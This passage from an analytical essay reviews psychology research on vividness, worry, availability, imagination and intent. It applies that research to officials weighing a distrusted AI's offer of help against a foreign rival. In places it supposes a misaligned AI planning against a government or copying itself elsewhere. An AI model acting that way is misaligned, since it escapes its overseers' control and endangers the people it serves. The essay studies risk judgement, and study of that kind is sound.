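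Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested this explanation with recorded messages on social issues. They told some participants to pay attention and let others hear the message as if by chance. The second group remembered less of the vivid message than of the dull one and found it less persuasive, although Taylor and Thompson's argument implied that vividness would help most with this group, who were free to ignore the message. Vividness made no difference among participants told to pay attention. A second experiment produced the same result.

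Frey and Eagly concluded that colourful language had distracted people from the point of a message. One of their messages argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because terrorists want publicity. The vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer observe that people who imagine such a terrorist on their next flight would probably want to be warned of the threat.

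Smith and Shaffer then tested whether the effect depends on how well the images fit the argument. In their first experiment, 45 students read warnings about smoking, drinking and overeating. The dull version said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another said that alcohol slows reactions "to a snail's pace". Students recalled an average of 6.5 arguments from the version with fitting images and 4.2 from each of the others.

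In their second experiment, 288 students read the airline message. Some read strong arguments for keeping threats quiet and others read weak ones, such as that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. People who think about what they read should agree more with strong arguments than with weak ones. On a nine-point scale, this gap in agreement was 2.6 points when the images fitted the argument, 2.1 points when there were no vivid images, and 1.2 points when the images did not fit. The gap differed reliably between the two kinds of image, but across the whole sample neither kind differed reliably from having no vivid images. The effect appeared mainly among students who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

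These results suggest that vivid details about a rival could interfere with judgement about that rival. A briefing that dwells on an enemy leader's cruelty, for example, might leave a casual reader less able to tell whether the evidence supports a 20% chance of defeat. But Frey and Eagly, like Smith and Shaffer, gave people only one message on each topic and did not ask them to weigh a vivid danger against a dull one.

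### Choosing between a vivid option and a dull one

Research on consumers comes closer to the decision about the AI, because shoppers compare options. *Spokesperson Fame and Vividness Effects in the Context of Issue-Relevant Thinking* (Heath, McCarthy and Mothersbaugh, 1994) found that vivid advertising copy improved attitudes and made people more likely to choose the brand when the competition was evenly balanced, either because the brands were alike or because people had to make a large trade-off between price and quality. Vividness did not affect attitudes when there was no competition between brands, and it had no effect when the trade-off was small.

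Heath and colleagues suggest that when options are evenly matched, people can't decide on the merits, so they fall back on features that would otherwise not matter. The choice between facing the rival and trusting the AI also involves a large trade-off. If vividness tipped the decision exactly at the break-even probability of 2%, it would do no harm.

A decision can feel balanced when it isn't. Officials who can only narrow the chance of AI catastrophe to between 0.5% and 10% may feel undecided across that range, although at 10% accepting the help has five times the expected loss of refusing it. If they then decided by how vivid the rival is, they could choose the option with a much larger expected loss.

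Pham, Meyvis and Zhou (2000), in *Beyond the Obvious*, looked more directly at how a vivid option affects a dull one. They asked 83 students in Belgium to imagine winning either a cruise or a slightly less attractive camping safari. Either prize was described only briefly. The students could exchange it for a second cruise, described in detail with a testimonial from a friend. The friend told some students about fantastic weather and exotic cocktails, and told others that the weather was "not so great" and the pool was too small.

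When the friend was enthusiastic, students rated their own briefly described prize as less attractive, at 4.90 on average instead of 5.46. The quality of their own prize made no difference to how they rated the vivid one. If vividness had the same effect with dangers, a vivid description of the rival might make the AI risk seem smaller even if nobody argued that it was small.

A study of holidays is limited evidence about dangers. The vivid option also came with a much longer description, so length might explain part of the result. When Pham and colleagues asked 44 people which prize had drawn more of their attention, they reported, on average, that the vivid one had drawn only slightly more. The average answer was 4.64 on a scale where 4 meant equal attention and 7 meant that the vivid prize had drawn most of it.

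Across four studies, Pham and colleagues also found that vivid information often influenced people with vivid imaginations less than it influenced others. People with vivid imaginations seemed to look beyond the obvious information and give more weight to details that others neglected. Vivid imaginations increased the influence of vivid information only when people had no other information. Keller and McGill (1994) found that easily imagined features of a product may have disproportionate influence when people judge the product by picturing it, but not when they analyse it.

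Together, the consumer studies make it plausible that a vivid rival would gain an advantage in a side-by-side comparison, at least when officials found the choice hard. They don't show how large that advantage would be when the options are an invasion and an AI catastrophe.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber helped to popularise the idea of a "finite pool of worry" in a 2006 article on why global warming did not yet frighten people. The idea is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. Weber drew on earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer.

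Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that economic insecurity during the recession that began in 2008 was the most likely reason for the decline in public concern about climate change. This could be because people have a limited pool of worry. But a recession also makes climate policies harder to afford, and people may play down a problem when they dislike the cost of solving it.

COVID-19 provided a better test, because it was a new and frightening danger that had no obvious bearing on whether climate change was real. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. If worry about the pandemic had displaced worry about the climate, concern about climate change should have dropped between the surveys. They found little evidence of a drop, and respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

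The survey had no comparison group that hadn't lived through the pandemic, so something else might have kept climate concern up. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a fixed concern for the British public. AI catastrophe is a much newer concern, so it might be easier to displace.

Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues examined worry and attention separately in a 2023 paper, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. They found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, but that people who worried more about COVID-19 did not worry less about the climate. If anything, they worried about it more, perhaps partly because some people worry about everything. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed pool of worry, and it is more striking because Weber worked on the study.

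Surveys can also make worry look like a finite pool. If pollsters ask people to name the single most important problem facing their country, war's share of the answers can rise only if another problem's share falls. Someone who switches their answer from AI to war may be just as worried about AI as before. Pollsters have to ask about each danger separately to find out.

### Do warnings about AI catastrophe distract from other AI harms?

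People have long argued about whether talk of human extinction from AI distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

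Hoes and Gilardi had participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its potential benefits. They then measured how concerned participants were about different AI risks. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

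With a sample of this size, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about one AI danger makes people care less about another. They are weaker evidence about attention, because someone can report the same concern about biased decisions after reading about extinction and still spend less time thinking about such decisions over the following month. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the suitably limited claim that people who talk about distant dangers do not necessarily become less alert to current ones.

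Institutions might also behave differently from the individuals in them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but notes that they don't settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

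It is difficult to show that this has happened. Suppose a critic says that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment in AI, and so drawn effort away from present harms. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the critic would have to show that the talk caused the increase and that the increase led people to neglect those harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the apparent link between the talk and the increase, which is that ChatGPT's success increased investment and also made people more worried about extinction.

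It is hard to show that rivalry between states distracts governments from AI risk. A government might increase its military budget and neglect AI safety in the same year only because a new party came to power with both policies.

### What does this imply for a foreign rival?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not involve a foreign rival, and their result may not extend to one. Both of the dangers they studied came from AI. A headline about extinction might remind people that AI is dangerous in general and so help sustain their concern about its other harms, whereas a headline about an enemy's missiles would not remind them of this.

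People also did not have to choose between the two AI dangers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, treats the result as support for a general presumption that one worry about AI does not distract from another. The presumption is reasonable when people can act on both worries together. Better security at AI companies, for example, could protect against foreign spies and also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. But a government deciding whether to accept a distrusted AI's help can reduce the danger from its rival only by taking on more danger from the AI. The government then has a motive to play down the AI risk, as people may have played down climate change during the recession.

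Budgets and staff are limited, unlike worry. Suppose a government has 20 analysts and a border crisis leads it to assign 15 of them to work on the rival. That leaves less staff time to investigate the AI, even if every official is as worried about it as before. Their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe will be less reliable, but it could as easily be too high as too low. The neglect would make officials more likely to accept the AI's help only if they took the lack of alarming findings as a sign that the AI was safe.

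A vivid rival could also distort the decision without reducing concern about AI. Suppose a frightening briefing makes officials treat defeat as a loss of 200 instead of 100, while their view of the AI catastrophe stays the same. The break-even probability then doubles from 2% to 4%, so they would accept a 3% risk that they would previously have refused. Surveying them only about AI would show no change in their concern.

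## How do people judge the chance of something that has never happened?

A group weighing an AI's offer needs to estimate the chance that its rival will win and the chance of an AI catastrophe. Officials can base the first estimate on a long record of wars, but no AI catastrophe has been recorded. Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser use the term "contemplated risk" for dangers like this, which people recognise but which haven't happened. Their example is a massive avian flu outbreak in the United States.

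### Recalling examples and imagining events

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people who rely on the availability heuristic either remember examples or make them up.

Their question about the letter R came from an experiment on memory. In it, 152 people judged whether R and four other consonants appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. FORRT's *Availability* page lists one replication, *Many Labs 3* (2016), which found the same error among about 2,900 people (*d* = 0.50).

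Ease of recall may not be the only cause of this error. Tversky and Kahneman chose these five letters because they break the usual pattern. Most consonants appear more often at the start of a word, so someone who knew that would also get these five wrong.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested how people judge things they have to construct rather than recall. They showed 54 people two grids, one with three rows of eight crosses and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Both grids have 512 paths, but 46 people thought the first had more, and the median guesses were 40 for the first and 18 for the second. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the first grid's short, distinct paths are easier to picture.

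A unique event has no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge its chance by trying to build a story that leads from the present to the event. They consider the event impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable story, and probable if they think of a compelling one. For example, a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while.

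The paper's experiments did not test these suggestions, and one of them counts against the idea that people overestimate a rival. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people in a conflict bring their own plans to mind more easily than their opponent's, and so expect too little initiative and imagination from the opponent. A government with this habit would underestimate its rival, and might also underestimate a misaligned AI that was planning against it.

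### What imagining does to an estimate

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he had a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the victory they imagined, but this made no difference, so picturing the result seems to have been enough.

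In Carroll's second study, with 93 students, those who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game than those who imagined a bad one. But the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's season record.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) reported that imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely if they were hard to picture. People seem to have treated their difficulty in picturing the disease as evidence that they wouldn't get it.

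Difficulty in remembering can have a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment by Rothman and Schwarz in which people listed either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. People found it easy to list three but hard to list eight. Among those with no family history of heart disease, the people who listed eight felt less vulnerable, even though they had listed more reasons to worry.

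These results suggest that asking officials to imagine an AI catastrophe could make them less worried about it, for example if they have to describe eight ways it might happen and get stuck after three. The evidence is moderate. Several research groups found that imagining an event changes how likely people think it is, but Carroll's studies were small, and a set of small published studies can exaggerate an effect.

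### A model of beliefs about new risks

Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, turned these ideas into a mathematical model. In the model, a person asked about a new danger recalls past experiences and then uses them to imagine the danger, a step called simulation. The experiences can be the person's own, those of friends and relatives, or events in the news.

The model starts with recall. Each memory *e* has a similarity *S*(*e*) to the event, between 0 and 1, which depends on how many features they share. Fatal pneumonia, for example, has more in common with fatal COVID than murder does. The chance of recalling a memory is its share of the total similarity of all memories *u*:

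*r*(*e*) = *S*(*e*) / Σ *S*(*u*)

Ten memories of one kind therefore get ten times the share of a single memory that is equally similar. The formula also produces interference between memories, because adding one increases the denominator and so lowers the chance of recalling each of the others.

The person then tries to imagine the event with the help of the recalled memory, and succeeds with probability *σ*(*e*), which is higher for more similar memories. Remembering a relative's pneumonia makes it easier to picture a death from COVID, even for someone who has never known anyone to die of it. The estimate based on memory, *M*, is the average chance of success, weighted by how likely each memory is to come to mind:

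*M* = Σ *r*(*e*) × *σ*(*e*)

Some people will instead remember an accurate statistic, *π*. If *θ* is the probability that a person relies on experiences, the average estimate across many people is:

(1 − *θ*) × *π* + *θ* × *M*

An extra memory raises *M*, and with it the estimate, if it helps people imagine the event more than their average recalled memory does (*σ*(*e*) > *M*). Otherwise it lowers both by taking the place of more useful memories.

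Bordalo and colleagues prove that people in their model overestimate how likely an event is if its true frequency is low enough. Memories of other events help them imagine it, and they have few real cases to forget. This fits the finding by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones.

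The proof that people overestimate assumes that the relevant record shows the event's true frequency. The record of AI catastrophes is empty, so the assumption would hold only if the true probability were zero. Without it, under the model, people could guess too high or too low, so the proof doesn't establish that they overestimate the chance of AI catastrophe.

### Beliefs about COVID

The model grew out of three surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020, before vaccines became available. Respondents estimated how many of 1,000 people who caught COVID would die, and they greatly overestimated this new danger. The median answer was equivalent to 3.3% and the mean to 8.6%, while scientific estimates were about 0.68%, so even the median was about five times too high.

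The answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 1.2% to 11%. Young people were far more pessimistic about themselves than old people were.

| Age group | Mean estimate of own risk of death if infected | Median estimate | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 8% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 69 and over | 3.6% | 1% | 4.7% |

Bordalo and colleagues attribute the age difference to interference. Older people have lived through many other troubles, and those memories compete with thoughts of COVID. This could explain why one group overestimated the same new danger that another underestimated.

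Other differences suggest that people drew on unrelated experience. Those who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than COVID put the COVID fatality rate at 11.8% on average, against 7.9% for everyone else. People who had been ill or injured tended to give higher estimates, while those who had experienced poverty, military service or other hardships tended to give slightly lower ones. The model predicts this pattern if people find illness more similar to a COVID death than those other hardships.

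The surveys also asked how many Americans have red hair. The third of respondents who gave the highest answers put COVID's fatality rate at 12.2%, while the third who gave the lowest put it at 7.0%. Fear doesn't easily explain this link. Some people may simply give large numbers for anything rare, but Bordalo and colleagues found that people with high red-hair estimates also tended to react more strongly to their experiences, whether those experiences raised or lowered their estimates. The researchers take this as a sign that such people rely more on memory.

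These surveys are a weak test of the model because Bordalo and colleagues designed it to explain them. The evidence for interference is especially weak. People with no past health troubles gave slightly higher estimates if they lived in a hard-hit state, by 0.08 standard deviations (*p* = 0.09), but living in one made no difference among people who had had such troubles. The model predicts this pattern, but a gap that small could be chance.

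### The cyberattack experiment

In May 2023 Bordalo and colleagues ran an experiment to test the model. They asked 3,000 Americans how likely a major cyberattack was to affect them significantly within five years. The attack had to disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power lines, hospitals or banks. The United States had never had a severe nationwide cyberattack, so this danger, like AI catastrophe, had no precedent.

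Before giving their estimates, some participants answered questions about a bad experience of their own (identity theft, money trouble or the loss of a loved one to illness). A control group got no such reminder. At the end, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how similar these experiences were to a cyberattack. The table gives the results for 1,703 participants who passed checks on their answers, with effects in standard deviations of the cyberattack estimates.

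| Experience | Average similarity to a cyberattack | Effect of the reminder | Effect of having had the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 5.95 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Money trouble | 3.22 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Loss of a loved one | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

As the model predicts, more similar experiences had larger effects. People who had struggled with money gave higher estimates of the chance of a cyberattack, even though money trouble is little evidence that one is coming. This result is more informative than the one for identity theft, which could be real evidence about a person's exposure to hackers. However, the effects of the reminders are small, and only the one for identity theft is clearly different from zero in this comparison.

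People who thought losing a loved one was relatively similar to a cyberattack did respond to that reminder, by 0.22 standard deviations. This supports the idea that similarity matters, but they rated similarity after giving their estimates, and having just called an attack likely might have made them more inclined to see the resemblance.

The evidence for interference was again weaker. If a reminder crowds out other memories, those memories should affect the estimate less. The results were in that direction but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). The effect was clear only among participants who gave high estimates on an unrelated question about snowy cities, which Bordalo and colleagues took as a sign that those participants relied on memory. The experiment also can't show whether anyone's estimate was too high or too low, because nobody knows the true chance of such an attack.

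### What the model implies for a rival and an AI

Applying Bordalo and colleagues' model to war and AI catastrophe is an inference, because they studied neither. Wars and hostile states supply many memories that closely resemble defeat by a rival. An official imagining an AI catastrophe has to draw on films, software failures or human enemies, which resemble it less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official has 50 memories: ten of wars, five of films and software failures, and 35 of other events. The wars have a similarity of 0.8 to defeat by the rival, and all the other memories have a similarity of 0.1. A memory with a similarity of 0.8 lets the official picture the event 60% of the time, one with 0.4 does so 20% of the time, and one with 0.1 does so 1% of the time.

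When the official thinks about the rival, the wars contribute 10 × 0.8 = 8 to the total similarity and the other memories contribute 40 × 0.1 = 4. Wars therefore make up two thirds of what comes to mind, and the estimate is ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 1%, or about 40%, compared with a true chance of 20% in the base case.

Suppose that, for the AI, the films and software failures have a similarity of 0.4 and everything else has 0.1. The films and failures contribute 2 out of a total of 6.5, and the estimate comes to about 7%. If the true chance is 5%, the official has overestimated both dangers, but has overestimated the danger from the rival more.

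Different assumptions give very different estimates of the AI danger. The table keeps the danger from the rival at 40%, so refusing the AI's help always seems to have an expected loss of 40.

| Assumption about the official's memories | Estimated chance of AI catastrophe | Expected loss from accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and software failures resemble an AI catastrophe somewhat | 7% | 70 | Refuse |
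| The same, with 65 more unrelated memories | 4% | 40 | Neither |
| Wars resemble it as much as the films do | 13% | 130 | Refuse |
| Nothing resembles it | 1% | 10 | Accept |

The model therefore supports the idea that people underestimate the AI danger only under some conditions. An official who finds the films silly might think nothing they remember resembles an AI catastrophe, and so put the chance too low. A long career spent on other crises could also lower the estimate by crowding out the few useful memories, much as age seems to have done with COVID.

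Experience with a human rival could make AI seem more dangerous too. An official who has dealt with a deceptive foreign government may find it easier to imagine a deceptive machine.

Experience of a rival doesn't always make defeat seem likely either. South Koreans have lived through decades of North Korean threats and missile tests without another full-scale war. In the model, memories of threats that didn't lead to war could make memories of invasion harder to recall. The hypothesis applies only to officials who readily recall war and see little in their experience that resembles an AI catastrophe. There may be many such officials, but we can't tell how many from the surveys or the cyberattack experiment.

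### Detailed stories and lists of causes

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine, but it can't make the story more probable. A war that starts with a blockade can't be more likely than a war that starts in any way. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people often break this rule, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion is only one of the ways relations could break down. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which probably made it easier to imagine.

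The effect is real but depends on the case. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports repeats of two versions with 1,032 people. In one, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. One group estimated that an average of 9.9 out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, while another estimated that 18.8 are both bank tellers and feminists.

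The other version described James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans and 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. The second group cannot be larger than the first, so these estimates did not show the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the fallacy had survived every experiment meant to disprove it, which now looks too strong.

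The way people answer also affects how often they make the error. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites earlier studies in which 87% of people made it when they ranked statements, 70% when they gave probabilities, and 22% when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. In the paper's own study of 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced errors in judgements about people, but not in a game where participants could have calculated the odds.

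A briefing could make defeat seem more likely by telling a detailed story of the rival's attack than by only stating the general danger. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from waging war with nanotechnology than for a defence against nanotechnology attacks from anywhere. The story about China is more alarming, even though the general defence would be more useful. Published scenarios of AI takeover could likewise raise estimates of the danger from AI.

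Detail can also make people feel too safe. Yudkowsky warns against reassurances of the form "you don't need to worry because of A, B, C, D and E", where disaster follows if any one of the five fails. Suppose a company makes five such claims about a distrusted AI, and each has an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false, leading to disaster, is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. That is about five times the break-even probability of 2%, although each claim sounds almost certain.

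Yudkowsky adds that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. With seven independent events that each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. An AI catastrophe might also happen in several ways. If there were five independent ways with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one would be about 4.9%, enough to justify refusal. An official who considered only the most convincing one would put the danger at 1% and accept.

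But a rival can also win in several ways, such as invasion, blockade or sabotage. An official who focused on invasion would underestimate the total chance of defeat for the same reason. This error makes the AI danger look small compared with the rival only if officials overlook more of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen than of the ways the rival could win.

### Yudkowsky's and Critch's arguments

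Yudkowsky's conjecture that people underestimate the chance of extinction because they have never experienced it draws on flood research. In 1962, Robert Kates found that people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. Burton and colleagues later found that dams and levees made floods less frequent but gave people a false sense of security, and that average yearly damage rose. Similarly, a government that has seen only minor AI failures might assume that AI can't cause worse ones. Yudkowsky offers no direct test of this for extinction or AI, and the COVID surveys show that people can also greatly overestimate a new danger.

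He also worries about what he calls generalising from fictional evidence. He observes that journalists writing about AI often mention the *Terminator* films, as if a machine uprising had happened before and might happen again. This could make an AI catastrophe seem more likely, or it could draw attention to the wrong kind of catastrophe. Someone who expects robot soldiers might see no danger in a helpful system that gives sound military advice.

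People often judge a technology's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it. When Finucane and colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, their views of both changed, in opposite directions. An AI that promised victory over a rival could therefore seem safer because its help was so valuable. They also found that time pressure made the link between judged risk and judged benefit much stronger, which is worrying if the AI makes its offer during a crisis.

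Yudkowsky says he once made this mistake about AI. He expected larger benefits from AI than from biotechnology or nanotechnology, and he did not worry about it at all. After studying the subject more closely, he still expected about the same benefits, but AI had become his greatest worry of the three.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a different selection of biases in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt from a 2018 draft. He looked for effects that had reproduced well, because many psychology experiments had not, and chose these five:

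- The illusion of control leads people to overestimate their chance of success. Developers might therefore fail to notice that they could no longer control a system.
- Scope insensitivity leads people to react similarly to problems of very different sizes. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000.
- Escalation of commitment keeps people working on a failing project. A team might go on with a powerful system that was hard to align instead of switching to a safer design.
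- Mere exposure makes people like things more as they become familiar. Developers who had worked with a system for months might come to feel that it was safe.
- Optimism bias leads people to think that they are less at risk than their peers.

The list doesn't include availability or the conjunction fallacy. For most of the five, Critch cites reviews that pool many experiments, including one of 208 experiments on mere exposure. These reviews are better support than a single study, but they can be skewed because journals favor positive results. They also differ from large replications with methods fixed in advance, like those for Linda and for the letters. None of the reviews he cites examined how people judge the chance of an AI catastrophe.

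Critch's biases would not all favour the AI over the rival. Overconfident officials might think they could control a distrusted AI, but also that they could beat the rival without its help. Mere exposure would favour the AI more clearly, since officials could come to like an AI they worked with every day and would have little such contact with the rival.

### How misjudged probabilities change the decision

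Suppose that a win by the rival would be a loss of 100 and an AI catastrophe a loss of 1,000. If the rival has a 20% chance of winning and accepting the AI's help carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, refusing has an expected loss of 20 and accepting has one of 50, so the group should refuse. If officials instead put the rival's chance at 60% and the AI danger at 0.5%, refusing would seem to have an expected loss of 60 and accepting only 5.

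| Judged chance of the rival's victory | Judged chance of AI catastrophe | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 5% (correct) | 20 | 50 | Refuse |
| 60% | 5% (correct) | 60 | 50 | Accept |
| 20% (correct) | 0.5% | 20 | 5 | Accept |
| 60% | 0.5% | 60 | 5 | Accept |
| 60% | 15% | 60 | 150 | Refuse |

Officials who made both errors would think accepting reduced their expected loss by 55, when in fact it raised that loss by 30. Either error alone would have been enough to make accepting look like the better choice.

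Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters here, so tripling both still leads to refusal. The break-even AI risk is a tenth of the rival's chance of victory, and the true AI risk is a quarter of that chance. Officials can overstate the rival's chance of victory relative to the AI risk by a factor of up to 2.5 before they make the wrong choice. If the true AI risk were 20%, they could overstate it by a factor of up to ten.

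The COVID surveys suggest that a mistake in the other direction is just as possible. Suppose the true AI risk is 1%, so that accepting has an expected loss of 10 and is the better choice. If officials overestimated that risk by a factor of five, as the median respondent did with COVID, they would put it at 5% and refuse, leaving them with an expected loss of 20. Small probabilities also leave more room for exaggeration. Nobody can overestimate a 20% chance of defeat by more than a factor of five, which would put it at 100%, but someone frightened enough could overestimate a 1% chance of AI catastrophe by a factor of 50.

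## Why might a human enemy weigh more than an impersonal danger?

Officials could correctly judge the probabilities of harm from a rival and from AI misalignment, and still give the rival too much weight because it is a human enemy. A rival is identifiable and intends to do harm. Psychologists have studied these two features separately, mostly using small sums of money and invented stories.

### Identified wrongdoers

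Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punish identified wrongdoers more than equivalent unidentified ones, even when the identification reveals nothing meaningful about them. In the experiment, as described in Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, participants could share their money with a group, which benefited everyone, or keep it. Those who shared could then pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had not. They punished more when that person was identified, and their greater anger statistically accounted for the difference.

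In such experiments, a person can be identified by as little as a number. In *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, Loewenstein and Small (2007) describe their earlier study of generosity, in which people with $10 could give some of it to an anonymous participant who had lost the same amount. Some drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just after. Those who drew it before deciding gave more, although the number gave them no information about the recipient.

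Later results are mixed. In 2009, Baron and Ritov expected to replicate the punishment result but found the opposite. Other researchers found that people were more lenient towards identified offenders for littering, breach of contract and alleged sexual harassment. Blanke and Twardawski suggest that victims punish identified offenders more, while uninvolved onlookers punish them less. A government facing its own enemy is more like a victim than an onlooker, so this pattern would support the hypothesis about visible rivals. But Blanke and Twardawski inferred the pattern from a few earlier studies, and it still needs the direct test they planned.

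The related effect of identifying a victim has also become doubtful. A 2024 reanalysis by Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that there is no effect on average, and several replications have failed. *Of facts and faces* reports a set of experiments on how onlookers respond to unfairness. Telling the onlookers the offender's or victim's name and a personal fact made no difference to their decisions.

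Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, found that people gave considerably more to a single victim when that victim was identified, but that identifying the members of a group of eight had essentially no effect. If the same is true of enemies, people might react strongly to a hostile leader but not to the state itself, which is a group.

Public debate about AI catastrophe mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. By contrast, officials considering an offer from a distrusted AI would be dealing with a particular, named system. Small and Loewenstein propose that identification strengthens whatever feeling people already have. Officials who were grateful for the AI's help might therefore trust it more, and those who were suspicious of it might fear it more.

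These experiments measured punishment and generosity, not judgements of danger. They give some reason to expect that officials would give up more to hurt an enemy they could identify, but no reason to think they would overestimate its chance of winning.

### Deliberate harm

The evidence about intent is more relevant because it includes judgements of how large a harm is. People consider intentional harm worse than accidental harm, a finding Cushman (2015) calls one of the most reliable in moral psychology. That could be a purely moral judgement, since someone can think a murder worse than a fatal accident while agreeing that each killed one person.

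*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) tested whether intent also changes how people see the damage. In one study, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* and in The Huffington Post, 80 people read about a profit-sharing company whose chief executive made a bad investment that cost employees part of their pay. Some read that this was deliberate, and others that it was an honest mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who thought the loss was deliberate saw it as worse.

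Across the series of studies, people also estimated higher monetary costs for intended harms than for unintended ones, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. This makes it harder to argue that they were only expressing disapproval. Ames and Fiske attribute the effect to a motive to blame, which statistically accounted for all of it. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* introduced direct measures of that motive, adapted from research on animals. The paper is by the same pair, so it is not an independent replication.

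In the base case, a modest exaggeration of this kind could change the decision. If officials rated defeat at 150 instead of 100 because the rival would inflict it deliberately, the break-even probability of AI catastrophe would rise from 2% to 3%. They would then accept a 2.5% risk, taking on an expected loss of 25 to avoid one of 20.

The 50% figure is invented, and applying the effect to war is a conjecture. Participants judged past harm, while officials would be judging possible future harm. Some of the extra loss could also be real. A country that loses a war may lose its freedom as well as lives and property, and officials can reasonably count that.

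### Terrorism and climate change

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a broader argument in a newspaper essay. According to Gilbert (2006), in *If only gay sex caused global warming*, the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, which terrorism has and global warming lacks:

- The threat is intentional. People are social animals and pay close attention to what others are planning.
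- It is immoral. Insult and disgust move people to act, but no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry.
- It is imminent. People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but the ability to respond to distant dangers evolved much later.
- It is sudden. People often fail to notice a gradual change, such as traffic getting worse over decades.

Gilbert supported this with examples, not experiments. One was that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody each year, than about influenza, which killed at least 250,000. But past deaths are a poor measure of the danger from anthrax, because an attack could kill many more people, and precautions may have kept the number low.

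COVID-19 also fits the argument poorly. The pandemic had no human enemy, yet Americans greatly overestimated its death rate. And people in the United Kingdom rated climate change as the bigger threat, although the pandemic was more sudden and immediate. Intent may add to concern, but people can be very worried without it.

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, similarly compared the Iraq War with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The war cost the United States more than the treaty was expected to. Sunstein argued that Americans were roughly weighing costs and benefits. They believed that strong action against terrorism would help them soon at an acceptable cost, and that strong action on climate change would do little for them in the near future.

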